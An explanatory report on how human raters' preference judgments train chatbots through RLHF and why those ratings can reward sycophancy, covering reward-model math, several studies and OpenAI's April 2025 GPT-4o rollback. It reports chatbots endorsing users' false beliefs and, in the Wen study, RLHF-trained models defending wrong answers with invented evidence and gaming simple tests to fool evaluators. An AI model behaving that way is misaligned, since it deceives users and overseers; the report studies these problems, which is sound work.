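# Policies, training and quality checks for the human raters whose feedback trains chatbots

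## Who are the raters, and how do their judgments change a chatbot?

A rater is a person who compares, scores or corrects a chatbot's answers so that a company can use those judgments in training. Research papers also call raters labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. Companies need raters because a language model first trains on an enormous body of text by predicting the next word, which doesn't directly train it to be a good assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody has managed to write a formula for "helpful", but people can say which of two answers is better, and they find that much easier than writing a good answer themselves.

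Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such choices to train a model. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

### One prompt, two answers

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot, "Since antibiotics cure colds, how many days should I take my leftover amoxicillin?" The chatbot drafts two answers. Answer A is "Smart to get ahead of it! Five to seven days is a typical course." Answer B is "Antibiotics won't help, because viruses cause colds. Leave the amoxicillin alone and rest."

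Answer A is sycophantic. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, through agreement, praise or validation, instead of giving accurate answers or sound advice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower definition and measures how often a chatbot endorses a false belief that the user's message reveals, whether the user states the belief outright or, as here, builds it into the question. The measure excludes mistakes that the chatbot would make anyway. A chatbot that also answers "yes" to the neutral question "Do antibiotics cure colds?" is just wrong about medicine. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to include answers that fuel a user's anger or urge impulsive actions, which may contain no factual error.

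A rater reads the prompt and two answers, then picks the one she prefers. Many interfaces also ask how strongly she prefers it. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that had no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie; the training step then discarded the strength of each preference and kept only the winner. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking raters to rank between four and nine answers at once. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

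The stored choices are called preference data. They record which of two or more answers to the same prompt a rater judged better, sometimes with scores or reasons. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. If both drafts had told the user to take the amoxicillin, one could still have entered the data as the winner.

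### From choices to a score

Training a chatbot takes far more judgments than people can supply, so the company trains a second model to predict them. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward, which estimates how highly raters would score that answer. To get from pairwise choices to a number, laboratories usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952:

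$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $e$ is the constant, about 2.718. When the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. The more $r_A$ exceeds $r_B$, the closer the probability is to 1.

Suppose that raters pick the flattering answer A in 70 percent of such comparisons. Setting the left side to 0.7 and solving for the gap gives

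$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

A 90 percent preference would imply a gap of about 2.2. Only the gap affects the predicted choice, so adding ten to both rewards would leave every prediction the same. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set the average reward of answers written by their own raters to zero.

In practice the company knows the raters' choices and has to work out the rewards from them. The reward model starts with poor guesses and is given a penalty for each recorded choice, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the rater picked. With a gap of 0.85 in A's favor, the penalty is 0.36 if the rater picks A and 1.20 if the rater picks B. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty. If raters prefer A to B by 70 to 30, the total is lowest when the gap is 0.85.

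To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons, so hardly any single pair gets a 70 percent vote. The 70 percent appears only across many similar pairs, and the reward model has to learn what the winning responses have in common. Shapira and colleagues argue that if those responses tend to agree with the user, the reward model will score agreement highly.

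Raters' feedback is also inconsistent. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In a side experiment, reward models were 72 percent accurate at predicting the choices of the raters they had learned from, and 70 percent accurate for unfamiliar raters. So a reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have, and it could not reasonably have done much better.

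### From a score to a changed chatbot

In the last step, the chatbot answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take no part in this step, which used 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because training on the score alone would teach it to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

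Shapira and colleagues give the outcome of this step in an idealized form. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by a factor that depends on the reward gap:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{\beta(r_A-r_B)}$$

The symbols $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ stand for the chatbot's probability of giving each answer before and after training, and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose the chatbot gives only these two answers and starts out equally likely to give either. With $\beta = 1$ and the gap of 0.85, it ends up giving A 70 percent of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With $\beta = 3$, it gives A about 93 percent of the time. Training can thus turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly fixed habit in the chatbot, though real training only approximates this formula.

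Commercial systems combine several rewards. OpenAI says it bases ChatGPT's rewards on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each reward matters as much as the choice of rewards, because a reward that favors agreeable answers does less damage when a stronger one counteracts it.

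Chatbot training now uses software checks and AI graders alongside human ratings. Software can check tasks with a right answer, such as a sum or a program that has to pass a test. AI graders, which are models that score answers in place of people, cover part of the rest. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

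### Four sources of feedback

Contractors do much of the comparing. They usually come through a supplier, an outside company that recruits, manages or pays raters for a laboratory. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers kept the team small so that they could talk to people who did the job full-time. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite earlier research in which Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's crowd workers and Anthropic's were largely white. We can probably infer little about the 2026 workforce from those profiles.

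Contractors without special training can't judge the responses to some prompts. Most adults can see what is wrong with taking amoxicillin for a cold, but few can judge a proof or an answer about how two drugs interact. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip items that called for expertise they lacked, and a laboratory that wants human judgments on those items has to pay subject experts. Such experts are in short supply, and Lambert writes that a laboratory has to book data on mathematical reasoning or coding weeks ahead.

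Laboratory staff give fewer judgments, but theirs have more influence. The InstructGPT researchers selected contractors partly by how often the contractors' labels agreed with their own, so the researchers' preferences influenced the data from the start. Staff may also contribute training data directly, as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions that the company may train on data from employees' use of internal-only versions. At OpenAI, experienced model designers try out each new model before launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Their impressions inform the decision to release the model, which is separate from the reward used to train it.

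Ordinary users also act as raters when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two answers side by side. They get no instructions or training, and nobody checks their work. How much their clicks affect training varies by company and product. Lambert notes that some applications use them only to compare models. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen asking for such a choice, but only presume that the answer trains a future reward model. Anthropic, however, states that it may train on chats when users submit feedback through its thumbs buttons. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs data to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, found the result noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update three days after release.

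### Who writes the rules, and who sees the results

The laboratory has the main say in what counts as a better answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as their raters', because they wrote the rating instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They had asked raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest admission of uncertainty. They suspected that this instruction led InstructGPT to hedge on questions with plain answers, and to decline to predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. They did not test the link, but if they were right, one line of guidance influenced the raters, then the reward model, then the finished product, and had a stronger effect than intended.

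When a laboratory uses a supplier, the supplier hires and schedules the raters. As Lambert describes it, the two sign a contract and then agree on instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases and priorities. The ratings arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth around \$500,000, might run for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the laboratory can expect to discard a larger share of those early batches because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, it hopes to see the data improving the model.

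Much of the checking therefore happens at the laboratory after the rating is done, and depends on the laboratory telling the supplier what it found. A team that cannot feed a new batch straight into its training system will take a long time to learn what was wrong with it, and meanwhile the raters carry on as before. Lambert also reports that suppliers have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

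Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, commit to safe workplaces and follow the wellness standards in its procurement contracts. Its two-sentence statement on crowd workers does not mention rating instructions or how anyone checks the ratings.

Raters see very little of what happens after they give a rating. InstructGPT's raters did not know the setting in which a given answer would appear, or how their choice affected the model. Unlike the laboratory, outsiders mostly cannot compare the instructions, the ratings and the finished chatbot. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that people outside the laboratory normally never see the rating instructions. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert hosts a recovered copy. He says the links from a company's written specification to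 its data, and from the data to the model's behavior, are largely unaudited.

Companies govern raters through written rules, training and audits. The rules tell raters whether a friendly tone can make up for a false premise. Training is meant to get raters to apply the rules even when the answer that breaks them is more pleasant to read. In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general singled out training, demanding that companies train everyone who provides such feedback on a sycophancy policy. Audits check for cases where raters preferred the more pleasant answer anyway, either in one rater's work or across the whole data set, where it's possible that no individual rater broke a rule.

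## Why do people's ratings reward flattery?

Raters usually choose a true answer over a flattering but false one when they can tell which is which. Ratings go wrong in less obvious cases. When two answers seem otherwise equal, raters slightly favor the one that agrees with the user. They also miss errors in well-written answers, and users give high ratings to advice that takes their side. Researchers still disagree about how much of chatbots' sycophancy comes from raters, and the newest evidence points to a smaller role for them than the early studies did.

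### What wins a comparison

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study on this question. The team, at Anthropic, tested five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Companies have since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date, but the team's analysis of the ratings is less dated.

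The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had used in training Claude 2's reward model. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier, more concise or closer to the user's own beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature adds to an answer's chance of winning when the other features are equal. It has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward gap:

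$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1+\alpha_2\phi_2+\dots+\alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Each $\phi$ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they tie. Each $\alpha$ is the weight that best fits the raters' choices. Using 23 crude labels, the regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 percent.

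Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points, so even an answer with the strongest feature would be chosen over an otherwise equal one only about 56 times in 100. When the user is wrong, the answer that agrees is usually also less truthful, which lowers its chance of being preferred.

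The regression doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. This is a serious weakness, because agreeing with a user who is right is just a good answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) made that separation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to score how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92 percent of the time.

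They applied it to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the source of the comparisons from 2023, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type their own prompts and vote between two models. In Community Alignment, a project designed to study differences in values, people in five countries picked one of four answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer won, minus the percentage in which it lost.

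| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and correct | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and wrong | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In every dataset, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 percent. Much of that difference came from cases where the user had a point, which weakens the claim that raters teach chatbots to flatter because they like flattery. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, because its visitors favored the more agreeable answer by a wide margin when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter.

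Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the rating setup explains part of the difference between datasets. That's plausible, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the setup. Nor did the advantage of agreeable answers vary consistently with the stakes. As the stakes rose, it grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

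Their results also suggest how correct ratings could still encourage flattery. Suppose that most users in a dataset are right, and that raters correctly prefer the answers that agree with them. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to favor agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this as a possibility but did not test it, since they examined the ratings without training a chatbot on them.

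### Answers that fool the rater

Raters can reward sycophantic answers unintentionally, because they believe them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that eating carrots improves night vision. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The answers were a bare denial ("I don't think that's right"), a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph supporting the user's mistake. To make the persuasive paragraph as convincing as possible, the researchers told a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 drafts and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

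The reward model for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic paragraph higher than the bare denial 95 percent of the time. That often-quoted figure probably reflects the weakness of bare denials as much as the appeal of flattery, because a one-line rebuff is a poor answer even when it is right. The sycophantic paragraph usually scored lower than a correction with an explanation, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

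Crowdworkers then compared the sycophantic paragraphs with the explained corrections, with five workers assigned to each misconception. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users in the prompts and had no stake in the mistaken beliefs. Their instructions asked only which answer was better and told them not to check facts elsewhere. The experiment therefore measured what people can detect by reading alone, which makes it a fair test of raters in a hurry but not of those who can use a search engine.

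Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when training exploits such blind spots. They hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each evaluator read a question about a long passage, a model's answer and its argument for that answer, then had three minutes to decide which of two options was right. Evaluators earned \$3 for a correct decision and \$1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers gave them practice examples and checked their error rates.

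In one version, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. After RLHF, evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more accurate. In another version, the reward model was trained on people's judgments of this specific task. Evaluators accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers as correct before RLHF and 65.1 percent after it. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

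The programming results were similar. The evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it. A pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Approval rose by 14.3 points, but correctness improved little, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 points. The model had learned to write code that passed simple tests and was harder to read.

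The models were persuading a judge rather than pleasing a user, so this isn't flattery in the ordinary sense. It still matters for sycophancy because the evaluators already knew their job was to find the truth and lost money when they failed, so a company policy against rewarding pleasant falsehoods would have added nothing. The experiments used small, very outdated models and tight time limits, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. I expect the problem to get worse as models write better arguments, but these experiments can't confirm it.

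### Users who judge advice about themselves

Users who ask a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly have a stake in the answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examines how people rate answers to such questions and reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that the poster was. Participants read either an answer that took their side or one that agreed with the forum's users. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

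People rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again. In an earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which covered two of the three experiments, the difference in rated quality was 9 percent in both. The sycophantic answers also made participants more certain that they had been right, by 25 percent in the live chats, and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects did not change significantly when the style was warmer or more machine-like, or when people were told that the advice came from a human.

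A company that trained on these ratings would reward advice that left people less willing to apologize. The users rated as they did because they had heard only their own side of the story and an answer that accepted it seemed good, not because they were careless.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings will favor agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. A user who holds a false belief will tend to choose the answer that matches it, whereas an independent rater may not share the belief. Results from Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own prompts, fit this conjecture for wrong moral claims. The overall results don't fit it, because agreeable answers had a slightly larger advantage in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena.

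Having someone else do the rating may not be enough either, because the participants who only imagined the dispute also rated the sycophantic answers higher. Raters often have to guess what a user would want, and those who do this by imagining themselves in the user's place may also take on the user's bias. Cheng and colleagues did not include a group of neutral raters, so the size of that effect is unknown.

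### How a slight lean becomes a habit

These preferences are mostly modest and would do modest harm if training merely copied them. But training may amplify them, because it multiplies the starting odds by $e^{\beta(r_A-r_B)}$, the formula from the previous section.

Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer the flattering answer to the honest one. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Take $\beta = 10$, which papers that divide the gap by $\beta$ would write as 0.1. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, training changes the odds from 1 to

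$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10} = 1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$$

At those odds, about 98 percent of answers flatter. Other splits among the raters give these results:

| Raters who prefer the flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 45 percent | 12 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 55 percent | 88 percent |
| 60 percent | 98 percent |

Nothing shifts at 50/50. On either side of that line, training exaggerates whatever the raters lean toward, including honesty.

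The result also depends on how often the chatbot flattered users before training. With the same 60/40 raters, a chatbot that began by flattering 5 percent of the time would end at about 75 percent, and one that began at 0.1 percent would end at about 5 percent. If a model is already confident of the right answer, whatever the user believes, there is very little flattery for training to amplify.

Real chatbots can give many different answers, and Shapira and colleagues prove a general condition for that case. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the share of sycophantic answers is then

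$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

Here $r$ is an answer's reward, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over all the answers the chatbot might give before this training. The covariance, Cov, is positive when sycophantic answers tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$ than other answers. So sycophancy rises if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards.

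When training pushes only gently, sycophancy rises if flattering answers have a higher average reward than corrections. A stronger push gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a chatbot has four equally likely drafts: two corrections with a reward of 1 each, a clumsy flattering answer with a reward of −1, and a charming flattering answer with a reward of 2. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5. At a training strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the share of flattery falls from 50 to 49 percent. But it rises to 59 percent at $\beta = 1$ and to 91 percent at $\beta = 3$, where nearly all of it is the charming draft. A laboratory that checked only the average reward would have wrongly expected flattery to fall at these higher strengths too.

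Strong dislikes among raters have a similarly large influence. Suppose 21 flattering answers are each compared with the same honest answer. Raters prefer 20 of them to the honest answer by 55 to 45, and reject the last by 99 to 1. The flattering answers still have a lower average reward than the honest one, because a 99-to-1 loss moves the reward about 23 times as far as a 55-to-45 win. Counting how often flattery wins can therefore give a misleading picture of how well it is rewarded.

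Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and for each they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

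They then let a chatbot draft several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of drafts grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the rewards favored agreement and fell on the others. Both changes were in the direction the theory predicted. For most questions, the reward models favored honesty.

The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the 98 percent in the example illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast of any product's behavior.

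Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda s$$

The right $\lambda$ provably stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. In the 60/40 example, the penalty is 0.41, the same as the reward gap, so the two answers get equal rewards and the chatbot still flatters half the time. The penalty is zero wherever training would reduce sycophancy without it.

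Two things limit its usefulness. It only prevents RLHF from increasing sycophancy, so a chatbot that was sycophantic beforehand stays that way. It also needs software that can detect, during training, whether an answer endorses a false belief. Agreement is often implicit, and training for high scores may teach the chatbot forms of agreement that the software misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who found that subtracting a similar agreement signal made the highest-scoring drafts less sycophantic.

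### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user feedback going wrong in a commercial chatbot, although the only inside account is the company's own. The update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of memory about the user, fresher data and other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the reward based on clicks probably contributed to the sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

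Before launch, the automated evaluations showed no cause for concern, and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable test results than to the testers' concerns and launched the model, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

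The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it measured whether users liked the answers. If flattery gets more thumbs-ups in training, it will also get more in the test, and the change will seem to be an improvement.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

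OpenAI then made several promises about its checks before release. It would treat problems of behavior and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It would also add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and try out some updates first with users who volunteer. OpenAI did not say how much weight it would give to thumbs data in later training, and it published no measurements separating the effect of that data from the effect of the other changes.

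A laboratory can give a contractor more training if she keeps rewarding flattery, but it can't do this with hundreds of millions of users, who never agreed to follow rating instructions and are entitled to like what they like. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the update went out, but users have no reason to consult it when they rate a response. The company can still choose how much weight to give their ratings, or ignore them altogether.

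Small changes in the weight given to the thumbs reward can have large effects. In an invented example, the main reward favors an honest answer by 0.5, and the thumbs reward favors a flattering one by 0.4. With $\beta = 10$ and even starting odds, training on the main reward alone leaves less than 1 percent of answers flattering. Adding the thumbs reward at equal weight raises the share to 27 percent, and at one and a half times the weight it rises to 73 percent. A useful signal could therefore do little harm at one weight and make most answers flattering at another, with no change in what users click.

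### Are raters really to blame?

Some commenters on AI safety forums think researchers blame human feedback too readily. They argue that models are sycophantic before RLHF begins, because a model trained to predict text learns that a passage with a certain slant usually continues with that slant. They also argue that ordinary people can easily recognize the flattery in the standard tests. If so, telling raters not to reward it, and showing them a few good and bad examples, should remove most of it.

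The claim about timing is largely correct. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy throughout Claude 2's reinforcement learning and found it already present at the start, so the scored comparisons can't have been its only source. That doesn't prove that text prediction caused it, since the model had by then also learned to imitate example answers.

The effect of reinforcement learning on flattery is less clear. During this training, Claude 2 gave increasingly biased feedback on work that the user liked or disliked, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from another model, the chosen drafts repeated such mistakes less often and bent less to users' stated beliefs. Shapira and colleagues found a model more sycophantic after RLHF than before it, though their theory predicts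 increases on some questions and decreases on others.

The amplification formula helps explain why both camps have a case. Earlier training sets the starting odds of a sycophantic answer, and the ratings set the multiplier. A chatbot may therefore give its first sycophantic answers because of text prediction, but give them often because of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2. Claude 2 was still sycophantic, so human feedback had failed to remove the habit even if it hadn't created it.

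Some sycophancy arises after the raters have finished their work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invite unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, with no further training. Without a profile, the rates ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent across models. This wide range suggests that laboratories' choices matter more than any weakness common to all raters, although the researchers don't identify which choices.

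The proposed remedy is harder to judge, because none of these studies tried it. The crowdworkers who fell for convincing falsehoods in 2023 had received almost no instructions, so their mistakes don't show how raters with a clear rule and examples would have done. Sharma and colleagues tried something similar with Claude 2's reward model, putting a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation it scored. The answers it selected were less sycophantic, but a perfect judge, which always chose a truthful draft if there was one, did much better.

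The study of personal advice gives the commenters some support. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, eleven leading models sided with the writer in 51 percent of those cases. The Reddit users had recognized the problem without any training as raters, which suggests that people who aren't being flattered can spot much of this flattery. A single rater with a few minutes won't match the judgment of a whole forum, but a rule telling her to judge as an outsider rather than as the user would at least help.

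A rule for raters helps least when they can't recognize the fault. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators for accuracy, and the evaluators tried to reject wrong answers, but they accepted more of them after the model was trained with RLHF. The commenters limit their argument to obvious flattery and agree that feedback fails when people can't identify the bad answer. A rule for raters also doesn't change what users click on, or stop a reward model from learning to favor agreement from comparisons in which agreement was right.

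Even for obvious flattery, a partly effective rule may not be enough. If the rule shifted raters' preference for the flattering answer from 60/40 to 55/45, the formula would still predict flattery in 88 percent of answers. Shifting it to 45/55 would reduce that to 12 percent.

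## What do the written rules tell raters, and how do they treat flattery?

Rating instructions are the written rules that tell raters what makes one answer better than another. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each published some of theirs in 2022, and none of those rules mentions flattery by name. Some would still have led raters to mark down a flattering falsehood, but others could have led them to mark down an honest correction. OpenAI's current rules do address flattery, but most of what outsiders know about how its raters apply them comes from a leak.

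### Inside the InstructGPT instructions

Ouyang and colleagues printed a long excerpt from the instructions that raters used in InstructGPT's final evaluations. It begins with the rater's job, which is to check that the model's several outputs for a user's task are helpful, truthful and harmless. Users sometimes imply the task without stating it. If a prompt consists of the first words of a story about a frog named Julius, the rater should assume that the user wants the rest of the story.

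Each of the three criteria has a definition and a list of examples. A helpful output follows the user's intention, which can mean answering the question the user meant to ask instead of the one they typed. A truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. She never did, and OpenAI wanted the output to say so rather than call the matter unclear. The same reasoning applies to the user in the first section who asks how many days of amoxicillin will cure a cold.

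The criteria can conflict, so the instructions also need to rank them. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. The published excerpt of the instructions comes from the evaluations.

The amoxicillin question shows how the order can change a rater's choice. The user wants a number of days, and the flattering answer gives one. A rater who puts helpfulness first and reads "the user's intention" literally could choose that answer, while a rater who puts truthfulness first has to choose the correction. Most raters would probably choose the correction under either order, because wrong medical advice doesn't help anyone, but putting helpfulness first, as the training order did, made the mistake easier to make. Ouyang and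 colleagues were exploring ways to make the model sometimes put truthfulness and harmlessness first in training too, particularly by having it refuse certain requests. They noted a risk that it would then also refuse innocent ones.

Even under the stricter order, raters could prefer the less truthful or less harmless output if it was much more helpful, only slightly worse on the other criteria, and outside high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and therapy. Suppose a user shares a poem and asks for edits. One output falsely calls the poem "ready for publication" and then suggests ten good changes. The other suggests one good change and makes no such claim. A rater could reasonably choose the first. That may be the right decision, since ten good edits are worth more than one, but the reward model receives only the choice, not the rater's reason, and may learn to reward the compliment as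 well as the edits.

For borderline cases, OpenAI gave raters a guiding question: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who is trying to help? The question is easy to remember and apply, but it asks raters to put themselves in the user's place. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who only imagined themselves in a dispute rated the sycophantic answers higher. Raters who follow OpenAI's advice may therefore become more vulnerable to flattery in the cases that the other rules don't settle.

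The rating screen also required raters to give each output an overall score from 1 to 7, answer yes-or-no questions about it, and then rank all the outputs for the prompt. The published screenshot shows eight questions, including ones on sexual content, harmful advice and whether the output "expresses moral judgment". None covers whether the output flatters the user or agrees with a mistake. A rater could flag the amoxicillin answer as harmful advice, but none of the eight questions fits the inflated praise of the poem.

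Flattery may have seemed a minor concern because of how people used the model. Only 1.1 percent of the prompts in the reward model's training data asked for a moral judgment, and 7.7 percent asked for opinionated content. Many users wanted the model to write, summarize or classify text, so this team had much less reason to write the rules needed when people ask a chatbot whether they were right to cut off a friend.

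OpenAI revised the instructions during the project as its researchers gave feedback, found confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. Revisions can leave errors behind, and a separate set of instructions for rating toxic text seems to contain one. Raters had to score how naturally an output continued a sentence, from 1 (implausible) to 7 (excellent), but in a later passage, two plausible outputs would each get a 2. The introduction describes a scale from 0 to 2, so the passage is probably left over from an older version. A hurried rater might have missed the contradiction and given good continuations a 2.

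A dated record of changes would help a laboratory deal with such errors if the laboratory also records which version of the rules applied to each rating. Otherwise, old and new ratings can cancel each other out. For example, if raters prefer the flattering answer 60 percent of the time under one version and 40 percent under the next, pooling equal numbers of both gives an average of 50 percent. The reward gap is then zero, and the reward model is indifferent to flattery, whereas the new ratings alone would have led it to penalize flattery.

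### Anthropic's loose guidance

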